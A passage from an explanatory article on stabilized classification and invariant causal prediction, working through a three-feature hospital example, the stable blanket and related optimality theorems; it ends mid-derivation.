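# Stabilized classification: choosing features that are both invariant across environments and predictive

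## What problem does stabilized classification solve?

Stabilized classification is a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome in settings that may differ from the ones that produced the training data. A classifier takes features of a case, such as a patient's test results or facts about a driver's car, and returns the probability that the outcome is "yes". Ordinary training picks the classifier that predicts best on the training data. That classifier can fail badly once something changes the features without changing the outcome. Stabilized classification is meant to prevent this by restricting which features the classifier may use. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) introduced the method, adapting it from stabilized regression, a technique for numerical outcomes presented in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams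 and colleagues, 2021).

Kühne and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car insurer that sets premiums using a classifier. The classifier uses a car's colour and amount of safety equipment to predict whether a customer will file a claim. Both features correlate with claims in the insurer's records, but only the equipment affects the risk. Customers can find out what lowers the premium by requesting quotes on the insurer's website. Installing safety equipment lowers both the predicted risk and the true risk, whereas choosing a different colour changes the prediction but not the chance of an accident.

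Something similar happens with US credit scores, which take account of cards that an applicant may use without being liable for the bill, typically a spouse's. For $1,000 to $2,000, so-called credit repair companies add an applicant, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-kept account, and the account's good history enters the applicant's record. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account is enough to move 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a better credit category, though their repayment behaviour doesn't change. The score developer FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might break a federal rule on spouses' shared accounts, it reduced their weight instead. Google had a similar problem with the keywords tag, a list of terms that a page's owner writes and visitors never see. It dropped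 the tag from web ranking after many owners stuffed it with irrelevant terms.

Measuring a feature can sometimes shift it. Lee, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, analysed a field experiment by an insurance company and its car rental partner, and found that people drive differently while a tracking device monitors them. The size of the shift correlated with the drivers' underlying habits, which the insurer wanted to learn. An insurer that overlooks this correlation can more than double its misclassification rate. A feature can also change without any human reaction, as when a hospital replaces a testing device.

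### Environments, mechanisms and interventions

This problem is hard to detect with data from a single setting, because colour really does help to predict claims there. The method therefore needs data from several environments, which *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) defines as groups of observations collected under different conditions, such as different sites, experimental regimes or periods. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries. These are the observed environments, and all other countries are environments where somebody may later want to use the predictions. The difficulty is using data from the ten countries to make predictions that also work in the others.

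That step needs an assumption about what stays the same, and structural causal models provide one. In such a model, each variable has its own mechanism, which is a function of the variable's direct causes plus random noise that is independent of the noise in the other mechanisms. The direct causes are the variable's parents, and the variable is their child. Its descendants are its children, their children and so on. Drawing an arrow from each variable to each of its children gives a graph, which is assumed here to contain no loops. Pfister and colleagues define an intervention as replacing one variable's mechanism while leaving the others unchanged. The replacement can be drastic, such as making the variable pure noise, or slight, such as keeping the same causes but adding a little more noise.

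Kühne and colleagues add a node E to the graph for the environment. An arrow from E to a feature means that the feature's mechanism may differ between environments. They allow no arrow from E to the outcome Y, so they assume that Y depends on its parents in the same way in every environment. This assumption fails if an insurer expands into a country with much better roads and doesn't have road quality among its features, because cars with the same equipment have fewer accidents there.

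Training a classifier on pooled data from all environments reduces its reliance on unstable features but does not eliminate it. Pfister and colleagues work this out for a small numerical model. A cause C produces the outcome, Y = C + noise, and the outcome produces an effect, D = Y + I + noise, where the shift I depends on the environment. C and both noise terms have variance 1. If I has variance v across the training environments, least squares on the pooled data gives C the weight (1 + v)/(2 + v) and D the weight 1/(2 + v). The weight on D shrinks as the training environments grow more different, but it never reaches zero. If v = 1 and the shifts average zero in training, the weight on D is one third. A new environment that shifts D by 10 then pushes the predictions off by 3.3 on average, more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in Y. A regression on C alone has no such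 bias.

### An example with three features

The same trouble arises with yes-or-no variables, and there it is small enough to compute in full. Take two environments, A and B, that contribute equal amounts of data:

- X1 is 1 with probability 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if X1 = 1, and with probability 0.2 if X1 = 0.
- X2 equals Y with probability 0.8 in both environments.
- X3 equals Y with probability 0.95 in A and 0.85 in B.

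It may help to picture two hospitals. Y is a disease and X1 is an exposure that causes it, more common among B's patients. X2 is a blood test that both hospitals send to the same laboratory. X3 is a rapid test that each hospital runs itself, and A runs it more carefully. (The doctor sees the test results before learning whether the patient has the disease, but the disease came first, so the tests are its effects.)

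The graph is E → X1 → Y → X2 and E → X3 ← Y. X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 and X3 are children of Y. X3 is an intervened child, meaning its mechanism changes between environments.

### Which subsets are invariant?

A subset S of the features is invariant if the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in every environment. Kühne and colleagues write this as Y ⫫ E | X_S, meaning that Y is independent of the environment E given the features in S. Pfister and colleagues, who deal with numerical outcomes, require only that the average of Y given those features be the same in every environment. The two definitions coincide when Y is coded 0 or 1, because the average is then the probability that Y is 1.

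One can find invariant sets from the graph without any arithmetic, using a criterion called d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows linking two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Information about E can reach Y only along a path, and the features in S determine which paths are open.

Most nodes on a path let information through until S contains them. On the path E → X1 → Y, a doctor who knows only a patient's hospital has learned something about the disease, because exposure is more common in hospital B. Once the doctor knows whether the patient was exposed, the hospital adds no information about the disease, so putting X1 in S blocks the path. The same holds for a common cause, which is a node with arrows going out in both directions along the path.

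The rule is reversed at a "collider", a common effect where two arrowheads meet. The path is closed there by default, and it opens when S contains the collider or one of its descendants. This is because knowing a common effect can make one cause informative about the other, even if the causes are unrelated. For example, a warning light might come on when the battery is flat or a door is open. Normally, knowing whether a door is open doesn't help you predict whether the battery is flat. But if the light is on and every door is shut, the battery must be flat.

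X3 is a collider of this kind, with E and Y as its two causes. Suppose an exposed patient has a negative rapid test. At hospital A, the test is wrong one time in twenty, so the negative result is strong evidence against disease, and the probability of disease is 0.17. At hospital B, the test is wrong three times as often, and the probability is 0.41. The probability now depends on the hospital because the doctor looked at X3.

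A set S is invariant if it blocks every path between E and Y. There are only two paths here. Only X1 can block E → X1 → Y, so an invariant set has to contain X1. E → X3 ← Y is blocked as long as S excludes X3. X2 is on neither path, so S can include it or not. The invariant sets are therefore {1} and {1,2}.

{1} qualifies because it is the full set of Y's parents, which is always invariant as long as nothing intervenes on Y itself. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) uses this fact as the basis of a method for finding causes.

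An open path allows a difference between environments but doesn't guarantee one, because the influences along two paths can cancel, so it's worth checking the other six subsets by direct calculation. For each subset, the table below gives the probability of Y = 1 in both environments for one combination of feature values, and the cross-entropy of a classifier fitted to the pooled data. Cross-entropy, measured here in nats, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.22 nats if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, and a classifier that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The figures assume unlimited data, so they contain no estimation error.

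| Features used | Cases compared | P(Y=1) in A | P(Y=1) in B | Invariant? | Pooled cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.38 | 0.62 | no | 0.693 |
| {1} | X1=1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes | 0.500 |
| {2} | X2=1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | no | 0.500 |
| {3} | X3=0 | 0.03 | 0.22 | no | 0.325 |
| {1,2} | X1=1, X2=1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | yes | 0.374 |
| {1,3} | X1=1, X3=0 | 0.17 | 0.41 | no | 0.251 |
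| {2,3} | X2=1, X3=0 | 0.11 | 0.54 | no | 0.252 |
| {1,2,3} | X1=1, X2=1, X3=0 | 0.46 | 0.74 | no | 0.192 |

The differences between A and B nearly cancel for {3}. Among patients with a positive rapid test, the probability of disease is 0.92 in A and 0.90 in B, because B's sloppier testing almost offsets its higher rate of disease. The probabilities differ noticeably only among patients who test negative.

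Judged by the last column alone, {1,2} is a poor choice, because every subset that contains X3 does better and the classifier with all three features has about half its loss. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on classifiers that have to work in new settings, describes the same tradeoff in general terms: unstable features can help in the training environment, so removing them may reduce accuracy there.

### What can go wrong at deployment

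Now suppose the rapid test breaks. In the deployment environment, X3 is a coin flip unrelated to Y, and half of the patients have X1 = 1. The all-feature classifier still applies what it learned from A and B, so its loss rises from 0.192 to about 0.658, only slightly better than predicting 0.5 for every patient. The loss of the classifier on {1,2} stays at 0.374.

Most of the added loss comes from overconfident predictions. For an exposed patient with a negative blood test, the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, so the true probability of disease is 0.5. The all-feature classifier instead relies on the broken test and predicts 0.88 or 0.12, depending on the flip. Its average loss on such patients is 1.12 nats, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5.

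The training data contained only a mild version of this failure, a drop in the accuracy of X3 from 95% to 85%. That's enough to show that X3 is unstable, but not to predict how much worse things could get. If the change at deployment is also mild, dropping X3 is a mistake. With the other numbers as above, the all-feature classifier does better as long as X3 is right more than about 75% of the time. Restricting the classifier to invariant features protects against a larger change, but it means accepting the gap between 0.192 and 0.374.

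The insurance also has limits. If the laboratory's blood test had turned into a coin flip instead, the loss of the {1,2} classifier would have risen to 0.654, almost as bad as the collapse of the all-feature classifier. Nothing in A or B could have warned of this, because X2 behaved identically in both. Kühne and colleagues are explicit that invariance across the training environments need not extend to new ones. Even where it does extend, it fixes only the probability of Y given the features. The average loss can still move if the new environment has a larger share of hard cases. (In the three-feature example it doesn't, because patients with X1 = 1 and patients with X1 = 0 are equally hard to predict from {1,2}.)

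Of the two invariant sets, {1,2} is better because it has a lower loss than {1}, the set of direct causes. It is the "stable blanket" of Y, the set that retains as much information about Y as possible without using the intervened children or anything downstream of them.

### Testing on a finite sample

The analyst usually has only a sample from each environment, not the graph or the exact probabilities. Even for an invariant subset, the frequencies in two samples will differ somewhat by chance, so the analyst uses a hypothesis test to decide when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. The null hypothesis is that S is invariant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the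 test were correct. The analyst fixes a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and rejects S when the p-value falls below it.

A type I error is rejecting a subset that is invariant, and the cut-off limits how often this happens. A type II error is failing to reject a subset that is not invariant. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects a non-invariant subset. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, researchers planning a study conventionally accept a type II error rate of 0.20, which means a power of 80%.

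Stabilized classification passes the subsets that the invariance test fails to reject on to the next stage, so low power does direct harm by letting through subsets that are not invariant. In most research, by contrast, the discovery comes from rejecting the null hypothesis, and a failure to reject changes nothing. Greenland and colleagues warn that a large p-value only means that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis. The same data may be no more unusual under many other hypotheses.

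In the example, a small sample can make the empty set look invariant. It isn't, since the disease rate is 0.38 in A and 0.62 in B. With 20 patients from each hospital, a typical sample might have 8 cases in A and 12 in B. A standard comparison of two proportions then gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the test doesn't reject the empty set. At this sample size, the test detects the difference only about one time in three. With 200 patients from each hospital, it detects the difference more than 99% of the time.

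Stabilized classification tests every subset of the features for invariance across environments and discards those that fail. Of the remaining subsets, it keeps those that predict about as well as the best one, fits a classifier to each, and averages the classifiers' predicted probabilities.

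## How did testing for invariance begin as a search for causes?

Stabilized classification begins by testing every subset of the features for invariance. This step comes from invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method for finding causes that Peters and colleagues published in 2016. ICP is meant to identify the features that directly cause Y, regardless of how well other features predict it.

The parents of Y are invariant as long as no environment intervenes on Y itself, so a list of all the invariant sets includes the set of parents. Everything except Y's mechanism may change between environments. The features can have any distribution, and the analyst doesn't need to know which mechanisms changed, or how. But if Y's mechanism differed, for example because hospital B diagnosed the disease at a lower threshold, a good enough test would reject even the true parents.

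ICP has three steps:

1. Test each subset of the features, including the empty one, for invariance at a level α, such as 0.05.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that all of these subsets have in common.

In the three-feature example, with enough data, the invariance test keeps {1} and {1,2}. Their intersection is {1}, so ICP correctly reports the exposure as a cause. ICP leaves out the blood test because {1} passes without it.

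Peters and colleagues apply the same logic to yeast genes. They compared ordinary cells with cells in which experimenters had deleted a gene. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the cells with deletions, so the empty set is not invariant for that target. After they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, no significant difference remained. ICP therefore reports YPL273W for this target unless some subset without it also passes, in which case ICP reports nothing.

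An analyst can create environments without experiments by splitting one dataset by any variable that is not a descendant of Y, such as the year of a patient's first visit. If the analyst split by a descendant, such as whether patients later needed intensive care, the true parents of Y would fail the invariance test, because patients who needed intensive care are more likely to have had the disease than other patients with the same exposure. Finer splits can reveal more differences between environments, but they leave less data in each.

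### Why 2^d tests need no correction

Write S* for the set of true parents and Ŝ for the set that ICP reports. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection. An intersection contains only what all its members share, so Ŝ contains nothing but parents. A valid test at level α rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. Therefore

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test does not reject S*) ≥ 1 − α.

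The proof needs no stricter cut-off, although running many tests usually calls for one, because the guarantee depends only on the decision about S*. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets, and some of the decisions about them will almost certainly be wrong, but errors about other subsets don't affect the guarantee. It holds even though the analyst doesn't know which subset is S*.

Mistakes about other subsets can't put a false cause into the output. Accepting a subset that is not invariant can only shrink the intersection. Rejecting an invariant subset other than S* may enlarge the intersection, but never beyond S*. In the example, ICP can name the blood test as a cause only if the invariance test wrongly rejects {1}.

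The guarantee concerns false causes, not missed ones. A procedure that always reported the empty set would satisfy it perfectly.

For numerical outcomes in a linear model, Peters and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for each causal effect. They compute an interval from every accepted subset and take the union. The union covers the true effects with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the procedure can now fail in two ways. The test may reject S*, or the interval computed from S* may miss the true effects.

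### Why the answer is often empty

The intersection is empty if two accepted subsets have no feature in common, or if the empty set is accepted.

The environments may not differ in a way that affects Y. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set is trivially invariant. The empty set is also invariant with two environments if the changes between them don't affect the causes of Y. Suppose exposure were equally common in both hospitals and only the rapid test differed. The disease rate would be 0.5 in both, so the empty set would be invariant and ICP would report no causes, however many patients there were. With unlimited data, adding environments either enlarges the set of causes that ICP can identify or leaves it unchanged.

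Small samples have a similar effect. With only 20 patients from each hospital, the test usually misses the difference in disease rates. ICP then selects no features, which is less harmful than predicting from the wrong subset.

Strongly correlated features are another common reason. If a hospital records exposure in two slightly different ways, a subset with one version and a subset with the other may both pass the invariance test, even though they have no features in common.

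Finally, every subset may fail the invariance test, for example because an unmeasured variable affects Y and differs between environments. ICP reports the empty set in this case too, by convention.

### Curved relationships and defining sets

The original version of ICP focused on linear models, where the test checks whether the same regression line, with the same scatter around it, fits every environment. This test can give the wrong answer if the true relationship is curved. Suppose Y is X² plus noise, and X is spread evenly around 1 in the first environment and around 3 in the second. The best-fitting line has slope 2 in the first and slope 6 in the second. X is the only parent of Y, and the mechanism that produces Y is the same in both environments, but a test that compares lines will reject X, so the proof above fails at its first step.

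In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) therefore tested the general hypothesis Y ⫫ E | X_S, as stabilized classification does. The environment can then also be a continuous variable, such as time, rather than a set of groups.

The general hypothesis is harder to test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that without further assumptions, no known test of conditional independence can keep its type I error below the chosen level and still be useful. ICP's guarantee depends on the quality of the test, so they compared several tests in simulations. The most robust approach was to fit one nonlinear model to the pooled data and check whether its residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) had the same distribution in every environment. Even so, high power was hard to achieve when Y had more than two parents.

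Heinze-Deml and colleagues also introduced what they call defining sets, which get more information from the accepted subsets when the intersection is small or empty. Suppose the parents of Y are known to be either {1,3} or {2,3}. The intersection is {3}, so feature 3 is a parent. Defining sets also capture the fact that at least one of features 1 and 2 is a parent, which the intersection leaves out.

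If a set D shares at least one feature with every accepted subset, then D contains at least one true parent whenever the set of true parents is accepted, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. For the two exposure records, D consists of both records, so we conclude that exposure matters in one form or the other. No such D exists when the test accepts the empty set, because no set can share a feature with it.

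Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied nonlinear ICP to national fertility rates, with nine candidate features and the continents as environments. The features include both infant mortality and under-five mortality. Infant deaths are also under-five deaths, so either feature may substitute for the other, which could leave no feature common to all the sets that pass the invariance test. The analysis pointed to child mortality as a key cause of fertility, in line with earlier work on Iran. Fertility there began to fall measurably in 1959, after rapid economic growth started in 1955 but before most of the change in ideas about family life, which came in 1967 or later. An explanation based on ideas therefore doesn't hold across all periods. The result across continents depends on the assumption that a continent affects fertility only through the nine features, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues call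 their choice of variables debatable.

### From causes to predictions

Using only the features that are certain to be causes often gives poor predictions. In the example, ICP returns only {1}, although {1,2} is also invariant and predicts better. If the environments are identical, ICP returns the empty set, so a predictor built on its output would ignore every feature, even though all of them are safe to use.

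In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) use the same tests for prediction. Much earlier research on moving a model to a new setting assumed that the distribution of Y given all the features is the same everywhere. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume this only for some subset of the features. They also assume that the subset remains invariant in the new setting. The training data cannot confirm this, but they doubt that anyone can prove much about unseen settings without such an assumption.

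Their main theoretical result is a worst-case guarantee. Let S be an invariant subset, and let f_S be the predictor that returns the average of Y given the features in S. Let Q_S be the family of all joint distributions of the features and Y in which Y given the features in S is distributed as it was in training. Then for every continuous function f of all the features,

max over P in Q_S of E_P[(Y − f(X))²] ≥ max over P in Q_S of E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²].

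Here E_P is the average under the distribution P, and "max" means the least upper bound if no single distribution attains it. In words, no continuous predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error over Q_S than f_S. (The distributions in Q_S must also have densities with respect to a common product measure. When the features take finitely many values, as in the three-feature example, this is automatic.)

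For any distribution P in Q_S, the proof constructs a second distribution, P′, that keeps the joint distribution of Y and the features in S but draws all other features independently of them. P′ is also in Q_S, since Y still depends on the features in S as before. Under P′ the other features carry no information about Y, so a predictor that uses them cannot do better than f_S. And f_S does equally well under P and P′, because it doesn't use the features that changed. So for any predictor f and every P in Q_S, there is a distribution in Q_S under which f does at least as badly as f_S does under P.

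Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem to classification by replacing squared error with any loss that is "strictly consistent for the mean", meaning that only predicting the true average of Y minimises the expected loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is the probability of "yes", so cross-entropy qualifies, as does the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. The share of wrong answers doesn't qualify, because predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "yes" and get the same score. The extended theorem covers all measurable predictors, which in practice means any predictor, and requires the worst-case loss of f_S to be finite. With cross-entropy and a yes-or-no outcome, it is always finite because the expected loss of f_S can't exceed 0.693 nats.

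### What the theorem leaves open

The family Q_S depends on S, so each invariant subset is optimal against its own set of changes. Kühne and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not help choose between invariant subsets, and that Q_S may include changes that could never occur.

Both problems occur in the three-feature example. The family for {1} includes the case where the laboratory's blood test becomes no better than a coin flip. The {1} classifier has a loss of 0.500 in that case, as in the rest of its family, while the loss of the {1,2} classifier rises to 0.654. The family for {1,2} excludes that case but includes a strange population in which every exposed patient has a negative blood test and every unexposed patient has a positive one. The two pieces of evidence then cancel for every patient, so the {1,2} classifier has a loss of 0.693.

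If only the exposure rate and the rapid test can change, {1,2} has a loss of 0.374 in every environment and is always the better choice. Comparing the two worst cases, 0.500 and 0.693, would favour {1}, but the strange population can't arise while the blood test works as it did in training. To choose a subset sensibly, one has to fix the possible changes first and then compare the subsets against them.

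Using an invariant subset can improve predictions on average as well as in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear model in which Y causes Z, and the strength of that effect varies between settings. If the strengths average zero, a regression on the pooled data with all features does no better in a new setting, on average, than one on the causes alone. If the average is not zero, Z is informative about Y, and dropping it is guaranteed to improve predictions on average only if the strengths vary enough between settings.

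### Choosing the most predictive invariant subset

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test every subset of features for invariance and keep those that pass. They then measure the prediction error of each remaining subset on validation data and use the one with the lowest error. Kühne and colleagues call this the invariant most-predictive subset.

The table compares the rule with ICP on four variants of the three-feature example, assuming the tests make no mistakes. ∅ is the empty set.

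| What differs between the hospitals | Invariant subsets | ICP reports | Most predictive invariant subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| exposure rate and rapid test (the original example) | {1}, {1,2} | {1} | {1,2} |
| exposure rate only | {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | {1} | {1,2,3} |
| rapid test only | ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2} | ∅ | {1,2} |
| nothing | all eight | ∅ | {1,2,3} |

When the hospitals differ less, ICP reports fewer causes or the same ones, because it has less evidence. The predictive rule uses more features or the same ones, because it drops a feature only if the data give a reason to. The rule is therefore accurate only when the training environments cover the changes that matter. In the last two rows of the table, the data don't show how Y would respond to a change in exposure. In the second and fourth rows, the rule relies on the rapid test, which may later become unreliable.

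Rojas-Carulla and colleagues ran simulations with six features, three of them causes of Y. The search recovered an invariant subset once it had data from more than four training settings. With more than five, it predicted about as well as a regression given the true causes. It usually excluded features whose mechanisms had changed during training and kept non-causal features whose mechanisms had not.

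They then tried the method on yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 gene deletions. For each target gene, they narrowed the other genes down to ten likely predictors and searched the subsets of those ten. They tested the method by predicting the target's activity in a held-out experiment that had deleted one of the ten. In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and a regression on all ten did well. In 269 others, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but didn't cause it. There the full regression did poorly, and predicting the target's average activity worked comparatively well. The subset search gave reasonable predictions in both groups, without using information about which group a problem belonged to, and made fewer severe errors than the full regression in the second.

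Rojas-Carulla and colleagues deliberately made the second group difficult by picking the cases with the strongest correlations. On a standard dataset of school results, their method did as well as pooling all the data. They suspect that the schools were too similar for invariance to matter.

The search also slows down quickly as features are added. It took 0.07 seconds with six features and 1.6 seconds with ten, and it was not feasible with 30. A greedy search, which adds or removes one feature at a time, handled 30 features in about a second, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

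### From one subset to an average

Like this rule, stabilized regression targets the best predictor among those built on invariant subsets. After the invariance tests, Pfister and colleagues average, with equal weights, over all accepted subsets that predict about as well as the best one, instead of using only the best.

They give two reasons. The first is that the best subset may not be unique. If the hospital data included a fourth feature unrelated to the disease, such as a patient's locker number, {1,2} and {1,2,4} would both be invariant and equally predictive, so choosing between them would be arbitrary. The second is that invariance tests are sometimes wrong, and relying on one subset means relying on one test result. Kühne and colleagues repeat the second argument when they adapt the method to classification.

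A single wrong acceptance is especially harmful to the most-predictive rule, because unstable features are often the most informative in training. Suppose the invariance test mistakenly accepts {1,2,3} along with {1,2}. The rule picks {1,2,3} because it has the lower training loss. If the rapid test then breaks, as in the earlier deployment example, the loss is 0.658. Averaging the probabilities from the two classifiers gives a loss of 0.437, much closer to the 0.374 of {1,2} alone.

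Averaging helps here only if it includes {1,2}. The method drops subsets that predict much worse than the best accepted one, so it may drop {1,2}, whose training loss is nearly twice that of the full set.

There is little direct evidence that averaging helps. In simulations by Pfister and colleagues, stabilized regression predicted better in new environments than instrumental variables regression, which has the same target in linear models but does not average. They attribute the difference to averaging. But the two methods differ in other ways, and the simulations did not include the rule that picks a single subset.

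## Which invariant set of features predicts best?

When several feature subsets are invariant, the stable blanket is usually the best choice. It contains the parents of Y, the children of Y that stay reliable, and any other features needed to interpret those children. In the three-feature example, it consists of the exposure and the blood test, {1,2}.

The stable blanket predicts at least as well in every environment as any predictor that avoids the forbidden descendants (the intervened children of Y and everything downstream of them). Using those descendants can improve prediction, often by a wide margin. When predictors may use them, the stable blanket is optimal only in the worst case, and only under strong assumptions.

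### Building the stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues illustrate the definition with a graph of five features. It has the same structure as the hospital example with two features added, age and referral to a specialist, so hospital names fit it well:

- Age affects exposure, the disease and the rapid test.
- Exposure affects the disease.
- The disease affects the blood test and the rapid test.
- The rapid test affects whether the doctor refers the patient to a specialist.
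- The environment affects exposure and the rapid test.

Write PA for parents, and let K be the set of children of Y that are not forbidden descendants. The stable blanket is

SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ K ∪ (PA(K) \ {Y}).

One can build it in three steps:

1. Take the parents of Y, which are age and exposure.
2. Add the children of Y that are not forbidden. The rapid test is an intervened child, so it is forbidden, and so is referral, which lies downstream of it. Only the blood test remains.
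3. Add the other parents of the children kept in step 2. The blood test has no parent except the disease, so this step adds nothing.

The stable blanket is therefore age, exposure and the blood test. Exposure stays in even though its mechanism differs between the hospitals, because a change in how common exposure is doesn't alter its effect on the patient.

Referral must be excluded because it is a descendant of a collider. The doctor refers patients based on the rapid test, so a referral gives information about the test result, whose meaning depends on the hospital.

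Step 3 matters when something besides the disease affects a stable child. Suppose eating beforehand distorts the blood test, and only one of two hospitals tells its patients to fast. A high reading then indicates a different probability of disease in each hospital, even though the laboratory treats every sample alike. Adding whether the patient has eaten as a feature removes this difference. Without this feature, the set would be less predictive and would not be invariant.

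Given this graph, the parents and the stable blanket are the only invariant sets among the 32 subsets of the five features. Exposure alone was invariant in the three-feature example, but it isn't here because both the environment and age now affect exposure. Exposed patients may therefore be older in one hospital than in the other, and age affects the disease.

Kühne and colleagues also give a linear version of this graph, in which every variable is a number:

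- disease severity = exposure + 0.8 × age + noise with standard deviation 0.4
- blood test = 1.2 × severity + noise with standard deviation 0.5
- rapid test = 1.4 × severity + 0.55 × age + noise with standard deviation 0.2

The rapid test is the more precise of the two, so leaving it out makes predictions considerably less accurate. The table gives the mean squared errors these equations imply for regressions fitted to unlimited data, before and after every rapid test result increases by 1.

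| Features used | Error with no shift | Error with rapid test shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| parents (age, exposure) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| stable blanket (parents and blood test) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Markov blanket (stable blanket and rapid test) | 0.016 | 0.345 |

The stable blanket has about half the error of the parents and is just as unaffected by the shift. The Markov blanket, which contains all the information about Y available within one environment, is far better until the shift exceeds about 0.45.

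### Between the parents and the Markov blanket

The stable blanket always contains the parents of Y and lies inside the Markov blanket. Which other features it includes depends on the interventions, and Pfister and colleagues point out the two extremes. If there are no interventions on the features, there are no forbidden descendants and the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket. If there are interventions on every feature, all the children of Y are forbidden and the stable blanket contains only the parents.

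Only interventions on children of Y make the stable blanket smaller. In the five-feature graph, changing how age and exposure arise removes no features from the blanket. If the hospitals differed in the blood test instead of the rapid test, the stable blanket would be age, exposure and the rapid test.

Pfister and colleagues use "non-stable blanket" for the part of the Markov blanket outside the stable blanket. It can contain only children of Y and other parents of those children. The stable blanket therefore keeps every direct cause of Y and leaves out some of its effects, so it can help narrow a search for Y's causes.

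Pfister and colleagues prove that, in linear models and under mild conditions, ordinary regression on pooled data gives every feature outside the stable blanket a weight that tends to zero as the interventions in the training environments grow without limit. The convergence can be slow. In the earlier model with a cause C and an effect D, the weight on D falls to 1% only when the variance of the shifts is 98 times that of the noise.

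### Best on average among the invariant sets

Pfister and colleagues proved the original optimality result for numerical outcomes in 2021. They showed that the stable blanket's predictor has the lowest squared error, averaged over the environments, among the predictors f_S for all invariant subsets S.

Their proof uses two facts about N, the set of all features that are not forbidden. First, every subset that blocks all paths between the environment and Y lies inside N, because including a forbidden descendant opens a path that no other feature can block. Second, N itself blocks all these paths. Adding features cannot hurt a predictor that uses the true averages, so N predicts at least as well as any of its subsets. The stable blanket contains all the information in N about Y, so it predicts exactly as well as N.

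This argument is about paths in a graph, but a test of invariance uses data. Connecting the two requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise by coincidence rather than from the graph.

A coincidence of this kind can make the wrong set score best. In the three-feature example, the rapid test might detect 83% of cases and clear 94% of healthy patients at hospital A, but detect 94% and clear 83% at hospital B. With unrounded percentages, these differences would exactly offset the different disease rates, so at both hospitals the probability of disease would be 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. The set {3} would then be invariant across A and B, with a cross-entropy of 0.325, which is better than the 0.374 of {1,2}. At a third hospital with other error rates, the probabilities would shift and the advantage could vanish.

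### Best in every environment without the forbidden features

Kühne and colleagues strengthen the 2021 result. Let f_SB be the predictor built on the stable blanket, and let R_e(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f in environment e. They prove that

R_e(f) ≥ R_e(f_SB)

for every environment e and every predictor f that doesn't use the forbidden descendants.

This improves on the older theorem by holding in each environment separately instead of on average. It also covers every function of the permitted features, including ones fitted to a single environment, and applies to cross-entropy and the Brier score as well as squared error. It also doesn't need faithfulness, because it derives independences from the graph and never infers the graph's structure from independences.

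In the three-feature example, suppose hospital B ignores A's data and fits its own classifier to exposure and the blood test, with unlimited patients. The best it can achieve is 0.374, the same as the classifier fitted to both hospitals. Fitting the classifier to B alone doesn't improve it because the probability of disease given these two features is the same everywhere.

The parents are never forbidden, so a predictor built on them is among those that the stable blanket does at least as well as in every environment. Someone who uses only causes for robustness could add the stable children and remain just as robust, as long as later interventions affect only the features already marked as changeable.

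The proof has three steps. The first shows that N and the stable blanket are both invariant, by checking every way in which a path from the environment can arrive at Y:

- If the path arrives through a parent of Y, that parent is in the set and blocks it.
- If it arrives through a forbidden child, the path has a collider at that child or further downstream. Neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set, so the path stays closed.
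- If it arrives through a permitted child, that child is in the set and blocks the path unless it is a collider. If it is a collider, the previous node on the path is another parent of that child, which is also in the set and blocks the path there.

The second step shows that the permitted features outside the stable blanket do not improve the prediction. They are independent of Y given the stable blanket, so the probability of Y = 1 given all of N equals the probability given the stable blanket alone.

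The third step uses the fact that only the true average minimises the expected loss. For instance, if the true probability of disease is 0.8, predicting 0.8 gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.500 nats, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.545. The best classifier restricted to N therefore predicts the true probability given N for every patient, and f_SB does this by the second step.

### Is it the best of all predictors?

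In the three-feature example, {1,2} does not predict best in every environment. The classifier that uses all three features beats it as long as the rapid test stays fairly accurate.

One can still ask which predictor has the smallest worst-case loss. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it measures each invariant subset against a different family of changes. Kühne and colleagues instead fix one set of possible environments in advance and compare all predictors on it. They then look for conditions under which, for every predictor f,

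max over e of R_e(f) ≥ max over e of R_e(f_SB).

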